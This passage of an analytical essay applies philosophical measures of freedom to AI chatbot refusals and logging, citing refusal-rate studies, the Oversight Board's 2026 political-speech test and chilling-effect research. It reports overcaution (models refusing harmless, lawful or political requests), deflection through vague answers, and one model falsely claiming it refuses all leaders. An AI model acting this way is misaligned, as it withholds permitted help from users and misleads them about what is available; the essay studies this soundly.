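Carter hopes that the rule about overlaps will also deal with near-duplicates. Côté objects that actions can be alike without overlapping. Two dozen pizzerias in an Italian city are all in different buildings, but they offer much less variety than two dozen restaurants with different cuisines. Very different actions can also overlap, as when a person watches a film, marks essays or plays chess at the same computer without getting up. This is a serious problem for applying the measure to chatbots, since nearly everything people do with a chatbot consists of sitting and typing.

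We might distinguish these actions by their consequences, but the resulting weights would be odd. An explosion takes up more space than the right dose of a medicine, so a refusal that stopped a real bomber could reduce his freedom more than a refusal to explain the dose would reduce a patient's. Carter could accept this, because he is measuring how much freedom people have, not what it is worth. But most people who complain about refusals probably don't have this measure in mind.

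In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (2004), Carter argues that some of the trouble with Pattanaik and Xu's axioms comes from confusing freedom with freedom of choice. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and either can increase without the other. Suppose two people have one option each. Others have blocked 99 further options for the first person and none for the second. Neither has anything to choose between, so the first axiom ranks them equally. Steiner's formula gives the first person a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 1.

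Côté accepts the axiom, and thinks it obvious that people with no choice are equally unfree. Carter's distinction still seems useful for refusals. If a user could get an answer from a chatbot or a library, and the chatbot starts refusing to answer, she is still free to find out but can no longer choose how.

### Graded availability

A refusal usually makes something harder to do rather than impossible, because the user can often rephrase her request, try another model or ask a librarian. The discussion so far has left out this difference by treating every option as either open or closed.

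In his footnote on the extent of freedom, Berlin mentioned how easy each possibility is to carry out. Côté quantifies this by grading each option from 0 to 1 according to the chance that the person would succeed in doing it if she intended to. He measures her freedom by adding up the grades. If every grade is 0 or 1, the total equals Pattanaik and Xu's count.

In an example Côté borrows from Garnett, a man wakes up in a room locked by a combination padlock, much like Kramer's prisoner with the hidden code. Under *graded availability*, leaving is very slightly available to him at first and becomes more available with every combination he rules out. A user who has to search for an answer after a refusal is in much the same position, but usually has a better chance of finding it.

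The grade depends on what would happen if the person tried. Carter also uses probabilities, but he discounts each option by the overall chance that someone will block it, whatever the person intends. Côté shows the difference by imagining a man whose enemy can read minds and blocks whatever the man decides to do. The enemy is unlikely to block any particular option, since the man probably won't decide on it, so Carter's method counts him as almost as free as anyone else. Côté's method gives him hardly any freedom, because whatever he tried would fail.

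A model that declines certain questions is like this enemy, though without the malice, because it does nothing until someone asks. Most people will never ask a chatbot how to pick a lock, so any given user is unlikely to be refused, but her freedom depends on what would happen if she did ask. When researchers send a model test questions and measure how often it refuses, they are estimating the chance that it would refuse a user who asked.

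If there are several ways of doing something, Côté suggests taking the grade of the most accessible one. This gives a simple way to handle substitutes. A refusal lowers the grade from whatever the chatbot offered to whatever the best substitute offers. (It is only an approximation, since someone who can try two sources has a better chance than with either alone.)

Graded availability also accounts better for deflection. On Côté's measure, a vague answer that a user mistakes for a full one can reduce her freedom more than an open refusal would, because she is then less likely to look elsewhere and so less likely to find out what she wanted to know. Kramer's view implied, awkwardly, that such an answer doesn't reduce her freedom.

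The grades will differ from person to person. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on an earlier version of Côté's argument, stresses this and adds that a person's resources can affect her grades. If a chatbot refuses to answer a question about drug doses, a doctor with reference books may lose almost no freedom, while a teenager with only a phone may lose a great deal.

Effort is harder to account for. If the novelist would be certain to find what she needs after three weeks in an archive, the grade is 1, and the refusal seems not to have reduced her freedom. The reduction shows up if we count combinations of actions, as Carter does, because she can't spend the same three weeks writing.

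Losing an option can make a person freer on this measure. Côté describes Willy, who plans to spend the week on job applications, logic problems and essays, but his friends keep inviting him to the pub. If they leave town, Willy loses the option of going to the pub, but he becomes more likely to succeed at each kind of work if he intends to do it. His total rises if those gains together exceed the grade of the option he lost.

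A student who has resolved to write his own essays might gain in the same way when a chatbot in study mode won't write them for him. The grades given to his options depend only on whether he would succeed in what he intends, so nobody has to appeal to his "real" self, as the rulers Berlin distrusted did. But if the chatbot would almost certainly have written the essay, his gains must add up to nearly a whole option to make up for losing that one.

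Adding up grades can also conflict with the idea that freedom requires choice. According to the 2020 commentary, a person with one fully open option can score higher than a person with several slightly open ones. For instance, one certain option gives a total of 1, while four options with a one-in-five chance each give 0.8, even though only the second person has a choice.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a user has four equally weighted tasks: correcting a chapter, understanding a lease, fixing a spreadsheet and finding the safe dose of a medicine. Each has an availability of 0.9 through a chatbot, so the total availability is 3.6. An update then makes the chatbot decline the question about the dose.

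If she has a good substitute, such as a pharmacist who is usually free to talk, the availability of that task might fall to 0.7. The total is then 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 3.4. If she has only an old discussion thread that gives her a 0.1 chance of finding the right answer, the total is 2.8. Simple counting shows no loss in either case, because all four tasks are still open to some degree. If the thread then disappeared, counting would show the loss of a whole option, even though her chance fell only from 0.1 to 0.

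The size of the loss depends on the baseline. Suppose that before she had the chatbot, each task had an availability of 0.7, for a total of 2.8. With the pharmacist to turn to, her total after the refusal is 3.4, which is higher than it was without the chatbot but lower than it was the day before the update.

We can also give the tasks different weights and multiply each availability by its weight before adding. Foster suggests such a weighted count as a natural extension of the theorem. The weights in the table always add up to 4, so the total before the refusal is always 3.6.

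| Weight of the refused task | Weight of each other task | Total with the good substitute | Total with the poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 (it matters most) | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 (it matters least) | 1.2 | 3.52 | 3.28 |

With the poor substitute, she loses 2.0 if the dose matters most to her and 0.32 if it matters least. The quality of the substitute matters too. If she loses a very important task that has a good substitute, her loss is 0.5, which is less than the 0.8 she loses when an ordinary task has only a poor one.

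Adding the grades directly also assumes that a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 matters exactly as much as a fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Foster raises the possibility of applying an increasing function to the grades before adding them. Squaring them, for example, gives extra credit for reliability. With equal weights, the loss with the good substitute then rises from 0.2 to 0.32, while the loss with the poor one stays at 0.8. We can't determine from the example whether squaring the grades is better than adding them directly.

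Côté would leave value out of the measure because he wants to weigh freedom against other good things, which is confusing if the total already includes them. He also discusses a worry, which he traces to Will Kymlicka, that a total weighted by value adds nothing to the reasons for giving people valuable options. But few people would want a company to decide what to refuse using an unweighted total. It seems sensible to calculate both, treating the unweighted total as the amount of freedom and the weighted total as a rough guide to how much that freedom is worth.

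Someone also has to choose the weights. A company could make its refusals seem less harmful by giving low weights to whatever it refuses. If the user chooses the weights herself, she has Bob's problem. Suppose she first gives finding the dose a weight of 2.5, but after a year with only the discussion thread to rely on, she stops caring and lowers it to 0.4. Her loss would appear to have shrunk from 2.0 to 0.32, although her chance of finding the dose is still 0.1. Costella's conditions may keep the task on the list, but they don't determine its weight.

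## What refusals take away in practice

The availabilities in the worked example are made up. To measure actual refusals, researchers send models batches of test requests and count how many they refuse. The refusal rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mostly because the requests differ so much. For example, a model that will repeat almost any Wikipedia article may still decline to help a tenant get around an unfair rule.

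The early tests checked whether models misunderstood harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. XSTest (2024) used 250 such prompts, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and OR-Bench (2025) used 80,000. Across 32 models, those with better safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests, as Pattison and colleagues recount.

Other researchers tested requests that are lawful but controversial. In one such test in 2024, most chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A year later, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ran a similar test, giving 64 prompts to each of eight models, and found that the models refused less often. The Future of Free Speech, the think tank behind both tests, now describes outright refusal as rare. It also found modest evidence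 that models sometimes argue against the position the user asked them to defend, which is of little use to someone preparing for a debate.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest refusal rates, from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, for requests to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. These refusals take away almost nothing by themselves, because anyone can open Wikipedia. The project is more useful as a record of changes, since it repeats the same requests at regular intervals. In early September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion, a change OpenAI had not announced. Someone who wanted GPT-5's help with a text on that subject may have been able to get it in August but not in September. Comparing a user's options before and after an update reveals this kind of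 loss.

### Help with breaking bad rules

Models refuse far more often when a user wants to break a rule. To test whether it matters how good the rule is, Pattison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests from imaginary users. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords and families, and the cases fall into five groups:

- The rule is fair, so a good model should refuse. These cases are the control group.
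- The authority has no standing to make the rule, for example because it seized power.
- The content of the rule is indefensible, arbitrary or out of date.
- The rule is sound, but someone applies it unfairly, for example retroactively or with no chance to appeal.
- The rule and its application are both fine, but the user has a compelling reason to break it.

One request comes from a journalist censored by an authoritarian government, and another kind of case involves a housing policy that discriminates by family status. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so the remaining injustices are meant to be obvious. They also removed cases in which the user's method, such as forgery, would give a model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers then put the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers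 without being told which model had written them.

The models declined 75.4% of the requests to get round bad rules, either openly or by deflecting. They declined 95.8% of the requests to get round fair ones, so they distinguish between the two, but not by much. The risk of sharing dangerous knowledge, for instance about weapons or hacking, doesn't fully explain why they declined the bad-rule requests. One of the checks flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases as requiring such knowledge, but models still declined 59.6% of the cases it didn't flag.

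The rates also depend heavily on the model. Grok-4 helped in 58.0% of the bad-rule cases, while the five GPT-5.4 configurations helped in between 7.7% and 10.8%. But Grok-4 also helped break a third of the fair rules, so it isn't clearly better at recognising bad ones.

Suppose a tenant's landlord forbids overnight guests, and she asks an AI model how her sister could stay without him noticing. On the causal view, the model doesn't make her unfree by refusing, just as the neighbour who doesn't clear the snow doesn't make anyone unfree. On the option-set measure, the refusal still matters, because good advice would have made her sister's visit more likely to succeed.

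The tenant may still get some help, though. The researchers wrote the requests so that users ask for help breaking the rule rather than challenging it. A model therefore counts as having declined even if it offers to draft a complaint to the landlord or tells her which law he is breaking. That answer might be more useful to her than advice on sneaking her sister in. The 75.4% measures how often models declined to help users break the rule, and some of those users would have got another kind of help.

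The result also doesn't mean that models decline three quarters of such requests from real people. The proportions come from the researchers' grid of rules and authorities, and real users ask about some of these far more than others. Real users also leave out facts, explain themselves badly and ask follow-up questions. Using a model as judge is less of a problem for the main result, because human reviewers nearly always agreed with it about whether an answer helped. They agreed with it much less about whether an answer had considered if the rule deserved obedience. GPT-5.4 judged that models did this in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, which is probably too high. The check for dangerous knowledge may also have flagged too many cases, which would mean that the 59.6% comes from unusually tame requests.

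### Criticising governments

The main finding of the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is that AI models are more likely to help users criticise some governments than others. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. In March 2026, its researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

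The researchers wrote in English from Australia, and the models ran mainly on American servers, so the user in this test wasn't subject to any of the restrictive laws. Evasive answers counted as refusals, including limericks that contained no criticism. The figures for eight of the models were:

| Model | Refused, permissive governments | Refused, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
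| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The gap appears in only some kinds of political requests. For both groups, the models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a government. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence against either group.

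The laws don't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training data, deliberate restrictions or both.

The researchers made each request five times, so their results also give a rough idea of graded availability. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump, three of the five criticising Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, and none of the five criticising Xi Jinping. The availability of these flyers on a single attempt was therefore roughly 1, 0.6 and 0, though five attempts are too few for a precise estimate.

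In one refusal to criticise Xi, the model wrote that it wouldn't do this for "any other political leader" either. The Trump flyers show that this was false. Like a deflection, such an explanation can keep a user from looking elsewhere, in this case because she believes AI products don't make flyers about politicians.

Nearly every model refused to write protest flyers more often than limericks. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found something similar in 2025, when most models produced abstract arguments more readily than social media posts making the same kind of case. Models seem to withhold help with public action more than they withhold ideas. This is a small loss for many people, who can write a flyer themselves without special knowledge. It is a larger loss for someone who writes poorly or has to write the flyer in a second language by the next morning.

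### Turning to another model

Users dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website that shows people two models' answers to their prompt and asks which is better. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time (many comparisons end in ties). Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still did the task won 38%, so people apparently didn't mind the warning if they got help. Users were more tolerant of refusals when the request was plainly sensitive.

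These comparisons are from before 2025, but they have a more basic limitation as evidence about freedom. When one model refused on Chatbot Arena, the other had usually answered on the same screen, so the user lost almost nothing. Her vote shows that she preferred an answer to a refusal, but not how much she would have lost without the second model.

Outside Chatbot Arena, users have to find a second model themselves. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how much models differ in what they refuse and in quality. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same site, by then called LMArena, to estimate how people trade the two off. Proprietary models gave better answers than open-source models but refused more, which let open-source models compete for the riskier requests. The authors estimate that proprietary models could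 gain an even larger share of the market if every model had to follow the same rules on refusals.

When a leading model declines a request, the user can often turn to a weaker model that will try it. In the terms of the worked example, the availability of the task falls from 0.9 to perhaps 0.6. The size of the drop depends on the task, since a weaker model can write a good limerick about a prime minister but may misread a complicated lease.

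The best substitute for a model that refuses may depend on the request. Some open models refuse more than some proprietary ones. Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download, refused at least 30% of the requests to criticise restrictive governments, while two proprietary models refused none. Grok-4, the most helpful model in the test of bad rules, is also proprietary. Company rankings are only a rough guide too. SpeechMap, a project that scores how far AI labs' models favour users' speech, placed xAI first of 19 labs, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. The post that gave this ranking also reported that xAI's Grok 4 Fast had done much worse than before, yet a version of Grok 4 Fast refused no flyers or limericks in the Oversight Board's test.

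Some apparent alternatives run on the same model. A bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and a creative writing app may all use one company's model, and they can inherit its refusals. A user who tries all three may think that she has asked three different systems and that the answer isn't available anywhere. Switching is also less useful when competing companies refuse the same things.

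### Details that are online anyway

A company can most easily argue that a refusal takes nothing from users when the answer is already public. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, even if the detail is available elsewhere online. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT won't reconstruct an attack, which includes explaining which weapons the attacker used and how he got them. It also won't compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

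The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". In April, OpenAI had described training ChatGPT to distinguish news, fiction and history from dangerous talk about violence. Explaining her work might have helped a historian under that approach, but it makes no difference under the new limits.

The refusal means she has to put the facts together herself. ChatGPT could have compared a dozen attacks in a minute, whereas the sources may be scattered over hundreds of pages. She can still find the facts in newspapers, court records and official inquiries, so she loses nothing on a simple count of options. If she has a university library and a free week, her chance of success barely changes either.

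Other people have worse substitutes. Suppose a victim's mother wants to know how the killer got his gun. The answer may be in a public report, but that report could be 900 pages long and written for lawyers. She is free to read it, but she may not find the answer, and the search may be extremely painful. The refusal reduces her access to the answer far more than the historian's, though it applies to them equally.

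If the information is easy to find elsewhere, the limit takes little from historians but also does little to hinder anyone planning an attack. If the limit makes an attack harder to plan, it presumably makes the history harder to research too. OpenAI could reply that a little extra effort deters attackers more than historians, or that it wants to prevent long, absorbing conversations about killing rather than access to facts. Both are possible. But if the company argues that users lose nothing because good substitutes exist, it also has to account for those substitutes when estimating how much the limit protects people.

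The same announcement contained measures that affect more than one topic. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. The novelist has reason to be nervous, because she has been discussing a bombing for months. Whether she keeps her access depends largely on how well the software recognises fiction.

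### Limits by predicted age

The October limits go further for teenagers. ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing in their chats suggests that they mean harm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes OpenAI as working to apply the limit "when we predict someone is under 18", so it depends on a user's predicted age rather than their actual age. The age-prediction software keeps checking new signals, so an adult it classified correctly in the spring could be moved to the teen version by autumn.

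A 19-year-old apprentice who installs burglar alarms might ask ChatGPT why a door sensor keeps failing. If the software takes him for 16, he may get no practical answer until he proves his age to Persona. He can still get the answer, so a measure of individual options would show almost no loss. But he can't get it from ChatGPT while keeping both his face and his ID private, and Carter's measure counts the loss of that combination. He can also ask his boss or look in the manual.

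A real 16-year-old with the same question has no such remedy and has to rely on his boss and the manual until he turns 18. He is among those who lose most from the limit, at least if he has no hostile purpose and few other sources.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many adults are in the apprentice's position. The company has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it hasn't promised to include the error rates of its age prediction. Even if the software misclassified only 1% of 100 million adults, a million people would have to identify themselves or accept a teenager's version of the product.

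Announced limits can also be much weaker in practice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes tests in which a nonprofit's researchers posed as children and judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, including some about self-harm. The tests covered different subjects from the October limits on weapons, so they don't show how well those limits will work. But they do give a reason not to assume that users' options match a company's policy. Users may still get an answer fairly easily despite a rule against it, which in this case is worse for the children, whatever it does to their freedom.

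### When other sources shrink

The other places people can turn to when a chatbot refuses may not stay as useful as they have been so far. People have long traded advice about unfair or absurd rules in public forums, such as the Reddit groups where workers complain about their employers, and the answers stay there for others to find. Pattison and colleagues argue that if people take these questions to chatbots instead, this archive will stop growing and may become harder to reach, while chatbots refuse to give the advice people used to find there.

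Suppose the tenant with the visiting sister has a 0.9 chance of success with a chatbot that answers and a 0.7 chance with a forum's advice. A refusal then lowers her chance by 0.2. If most of the forum's regulars leave for chatbots and its advice goes out of date, her chance with the forum might fall to 0.4. The same refusal would then lower her chance by 0.5, even though the company's policy hasn't changed. Like the resident whose town closed its library, she would also be worse off than if nobody had invented chatbots.

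This is a prediction, and Pattison and colleagues didn't measure whether it is coming true. It may be wrong, because old posts stay online for a while and the questions that chatbots refuse are the ones people still have a reason to post. But those questions still need answers, and the people who used to answer them may have come to the forum for its easier questions and stopped coming once a chatbot could handle those.

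Search engines are the other main substitute, but companies now build search and summarisation tools on the same kind of model as chatbots, as Dai and colleagues note. A search engine that puts a model's summary at the top of the page could carry over the model's refusals, and a user in a hurry might stop there. She can still read the pages herself as long as the engine also lists the links.

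## Whether being logged makes a user less free

Unlike a refusal, logging doesn't have to withhold anything from the user. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether she is drinking too much and gets a frank, useful answer. The company stores the conversation, but nobody ever reads it. She did what she wanted to do, so it isn't obvious how the record could have made her less free.

There are three possible explanations of how logging makes the teacher less free. She couldn't both ask the question and keep it secret. The record may put her off asking the next one. Someone may also use the record against her later, for example in a custody dispute. Each explanation suits a different measure of freedom, and the same logging policy can reduce freedom by one measure but not by another.

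### Asking in secret

On Carter's measure, the teacher has lost a combination of acts, because she can't both ask about her drinking and keep it to herself, though she can do either one. Similarly, a user under threat of a ban can't both ask again and keep their account. The teacher's loss counts whether or not she knows about the logging or minds it.

Keeping a secret is clearly something people do, sometimes with a lot of effort, so it avoids the difficulty with "talking unobserved", which was that going unobserved is something that happens to the user and not something she does. But if being unable to both ask a question and keep it secret makes her less free, then telling anyone anything also removes a combination of actions, since she can't tell her doctor about her drinking and also keep it from her doctor. The difference is that a doctor has to know about the drinking in order to help,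 whereas a chatbot could answer and then discard the text. On the causal view, the company's decision to store the text therefore prevents her from asking in secret.

As with refusals, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. A logged user has lost the combination of using the chatbot and leaving no record, but she may have lost nothing compared with having no chatbot at all. The record also gives her options, because she can return to the conversation next week without explaining everything again. Christakis (2026), in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, reports that Gemini users who turn off the setting that lets Google reuse their chats more broadly generally can't save those chats either. He recommends that companies stop making users choose between keeping their history and protecting their privacy.

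The combination argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the loss matters. A user who asks a chatbot to correct her commas loses the same kind of combination as the teacher. Someone who can run an open model on her own computer doesn't lose it.

### Whether fear is a constraint

A teacher types a question about hiding a hangover from her class, wonders who might read it, and deletes it. This is a *chilling effect*, in which people avoid lawful acts because they fear being watched or punished.

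On both Kramer's and Côté's views, her fear is a reason not to ask rather than a constraint. For Kramer, she was still free to ask, like Kathy in the unlocked shed. She also loses nothing on Côté's measure, because an option's grade depends on her chance of succeeding if she intended to, and fear changes what she intends. The grade would fall, however, if fear made her ask so vaguely that she got a worse answer.

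The punishment she fears may still constrain her. If her school would obtain the question and dismiss her for it, she can't both ask it and keep her job, and Carter would count that as a loss of freedom even if she weren't afraid. If nobody would ever punish her, she has lost only the ability to ask in secret, however frightened she is.

Fear can reduce freedom in more cases on Garnett's account, because he holds that a successful bluff makes people less free. Ordinary logging isn't coercion in his sense because it involves no instruction, but some warnings about surveillance do. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, quote a message in which the Chinese government tells internet users that the cyber police "are right by your side" and that users will show restraint in what they write. On Garnett's account, this could make people less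 free even if the police never read what they write. Believers in positive liberty could go further and count a groundless fear as a barrier in itself, as some of them count irrational desires.

### A model of self-censorship

Daymude and colleagues set out mathematically when people in this position speak, moderate what they say or stay silent. In their model an authority, which could be a government, a company or a social media platform, watches a population. Each person has a level of dissent she would like to express, *d*, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much of it to express. The authority's policy has three parts:

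- *Tolerance*, *t*, is the highest level of dissent that it leaves unpunished.
- *Surveillance*, *s*, is the chance that it notices even the mildest act. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so its chance of noticing an act at level *a* is s + (1 − s) × a.
- *Severity*, *p*, is the size of the punishment.

People also differ in boldness, *b*, which is how much they care about saying what they want compared with avoiding punishment.

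Anyone whose desired level is within the authority's tolerance simply speaks. Suppose the punishment is the same for every offence. Anyone else then does best either to say exactly as much as the authority tolerates or to say everything. She says everything if

b × (d − t) > p × (s + (1 − s) × d).

The left side is what she gains by speaking fully, and the right side is the punishment she should expect on average.

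For example, someone with a desired level of 0.8 and a boldness of 1.4 might face a tolerance of 0.2 and a severity of 1. Her gain from speaking fully is 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. With surveillance at 0, the expected punishment is 0.8, so she speaks fully. If surveillance rises to 0.5, the expected punishment rises to 0.9 and she cuts back to 0.2. Halving the severity then lowers the expected punishment to 0.45, and she speaks fully again.

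Changes in tolerance have less predictable effects. If the authority stops tolerating anything while surveillance is 0.5 and severity is 1, anyone who cuts back must stay completely silent. For a bold person who had been willing to moderate what she said, this raises the gain from speaking to 1.12, so she speaks out in full, although someone with a boldness of 1 would fall silent.

If the punishment instead grows with the offence, people may cut back only partly. With surveillance at 0.5, tolerance at 0.2 and severity at 2, the woman with a boldness of 1.4 does best by speaking at a level of 0.3. An equally bold person who only wanted to speak at that level does so freely.

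An authority that tolerates nothing, notices everything and threatens severe enough punishment can silence everyone without punishing anybody. Someone who measured freedom by counting punishments would then find no interference in the society where people say the least. In simulations with 100,000 people, an authority that adjusted its policy in small steps often ended up close to this extreme, but a bold enough population could prevent this.

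An AI company is not much like this authority, because it wants people to keep talking and has no wish to punish a teacher for asking about alcohol. When the expected punishment is close to zero, the model predicts almost no self-censorship, however many records the company keeps. But this depends on what users believe. The teacher will hold back if she thinks her school can see her chats, even if it can't, and will speak freely if she has never thought about it.

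### After the 2013 disclosures

Most of the evidence on chilling effects comes from studies of government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme under which the agency collected data from internet companies. Millions of people learned at about the same time that someone might be watching them, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after the news.

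Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance. He chose articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, using a list of terms that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism. According to a review in The Signpost, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), he fitted one trend line to the views before the disclosures and another to those after, and found an immediate drop of more than 30%. The news site Common Dreams (2016) reported a drop of 20%, so the size seems to depend on the comparison.

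The Signpost points out that Penney's data covered only desktop computers, while readers were gradually switching to phones. That shift could explain a slow decline but not a sudden drop, and Penney also checked the trend for Wikipedia as a whole. A more serious worry is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, in which case some of the drop would have happened anyway.

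Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. According to Priceonomics, Americans cut back on searches that might get them into trouble with the government, such as "nerve agent", but not on embarrassing ones, while people in other countries cut back on both. The American pattern looks more like fear of punishment than a general dislike of being watched.

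The fear may not have lasted. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked American web use until January 2014 and found that interest in privacy soon returned to its old level or fell below it. Use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously, rose by at most 10%, and only in the third to fifth weeks. Many more people searched for the new royal baby than for topics related to PRISM. This is evidence against a lasting change in habits, but not against Penney's result, because people can stop reading about subjects such as dirty bombs without installing privacy software.

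Evidence from events like these can't rule out other causes, so Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran an experiment with 827 Swiss internet users, reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). Over six weeks, they sent each participant 19 news articles on sensitive subjects, randomly choosing whether each article mentioned data collection. For instance, one version of an article covered American abortion bans, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

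After an article that mentioned data collection, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for related information fell by about 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by about 23%. These effects are small and seem mostly momentary. People who happened to receive more of these articles overall were less comfortable searching, but not clearly less willing to share opinions or personal details. In later discussions, some participants said they held back less in the study than in ordinary life because they trusted the university. The experiment is good evidence that *reminding* people of surveillance can make them slightly less willing to search and share. It doesn't show what happens when a company collects more or less data without mentioning it.

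### Experiments on chatbot users

No published experiment appears to vary whether a chatbot's provider keeps records and measure what people then ask. The closest is probably *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), in which 127 Americans talked to a chatbot that called itself either a stranger who wouldn't remember them or a companion who would. When the chatbot asked about loneliness, people rated their comfort at 5.98 on a seven-point scale with the stranger and 5.53 with the companion. The difference was significant only if loneliness came up in the first of two conversations, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they wrote.

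The two chatbots differed in more than memory, since one of them also acted like a friend. The researchers also logged everything both groups wrote, so people who had been told the chatbot would forget them could feel unrecorded even though their words were kept. The researchers didn't read what those people wrote.

Other studies can only suggest a cause. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine women worried that the government might see their chats about subjects such as abortion, and one suspected that certain prompts were "red flags". In a Chinese study that *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises, people found disclosing mental-health information much less acceptable if someone would store it or pass it on. Many of them still told chatbots such things because it was convenient and they believed, sometimes wrongly, that what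 they said would stay confidential.

### Logging that users don't know about

Users can't fear logging they don't know about. The search company DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026 and found that only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats (*Survey*, 2026). The company also asked about five other facts, such as that employees can review chats, and 43% of respondents knew none of the six. Among self-described active AI users, about a third knew none. Of the AI users surveyed, 32% had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors.

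PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that DuckDuckGo sells a private chat service that competes with the companies it was asking about. DuckDuckGo also chose the questions and recruited people through an online panel, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the general picture is probably right, because academic surveys also find that users know little. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British chatbot users for *Hoovered up as a data point* and found that only 7% had opted out of letting companies train on their chats. Many believed that a model could later unlearn what they had told it.

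This ignorance creates a puzzle for the deterrence explanation. If logging reduced freedom only by frightening people, a company could make its users freer by hiding its records from them, and a journalist who exposed the records would make them less free. But people who don't know about the records say more, so they have more to lose. The combination argument gives a more sensible result, because secret and open logging remove the same combination. Open logging at least lets the teacher decide whether to ask, or look for a chatbot that stores less.

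Telling people about logging doesn't necessarily frighten them much, either. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students in which teaching them about privacy didn't significantly change their behavior. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that, among people who used chatbots for mental health, those who knew more about data practices weren't reliably more worried or more careful. Some did switch from ChatGPT to Claude because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time.

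Not all caution is a loss worth regretting. The 267 Americans surveyed by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, were reluctant to give chatbots their credit card numbers, which is sensible. The teacher's deleted question is different because she needed the answer and should have been able to ask safely.

### What someone could do with the record

The remaining explanation is that a record raises the chance that other people will later stop the user from doing something else. Suppose that two years later the teacher's husband sues for custody, his lawyer obtains her chats, and the court limits her time with her children. The record didn't stop her from doing anything when the company made it, but Carter's measure can count this added risk from the start, because it discounts each option by the chance that someone will block it. Republicans would object even if nobody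 ever used the record, because someone has power over her.

A record can also help the user. If the police questioned the novelist, her months of chats about chapter nine would be good evidence that the courthouse bombing was fiction.

Nobody can predict all the uses of a stored chat. In November 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it, PPC Land reports. The conversations were a random sample going back to December 2022. Although they were de-identified, the users had no part in the lawsuit and presumably hadn't considered it when they wrote them.

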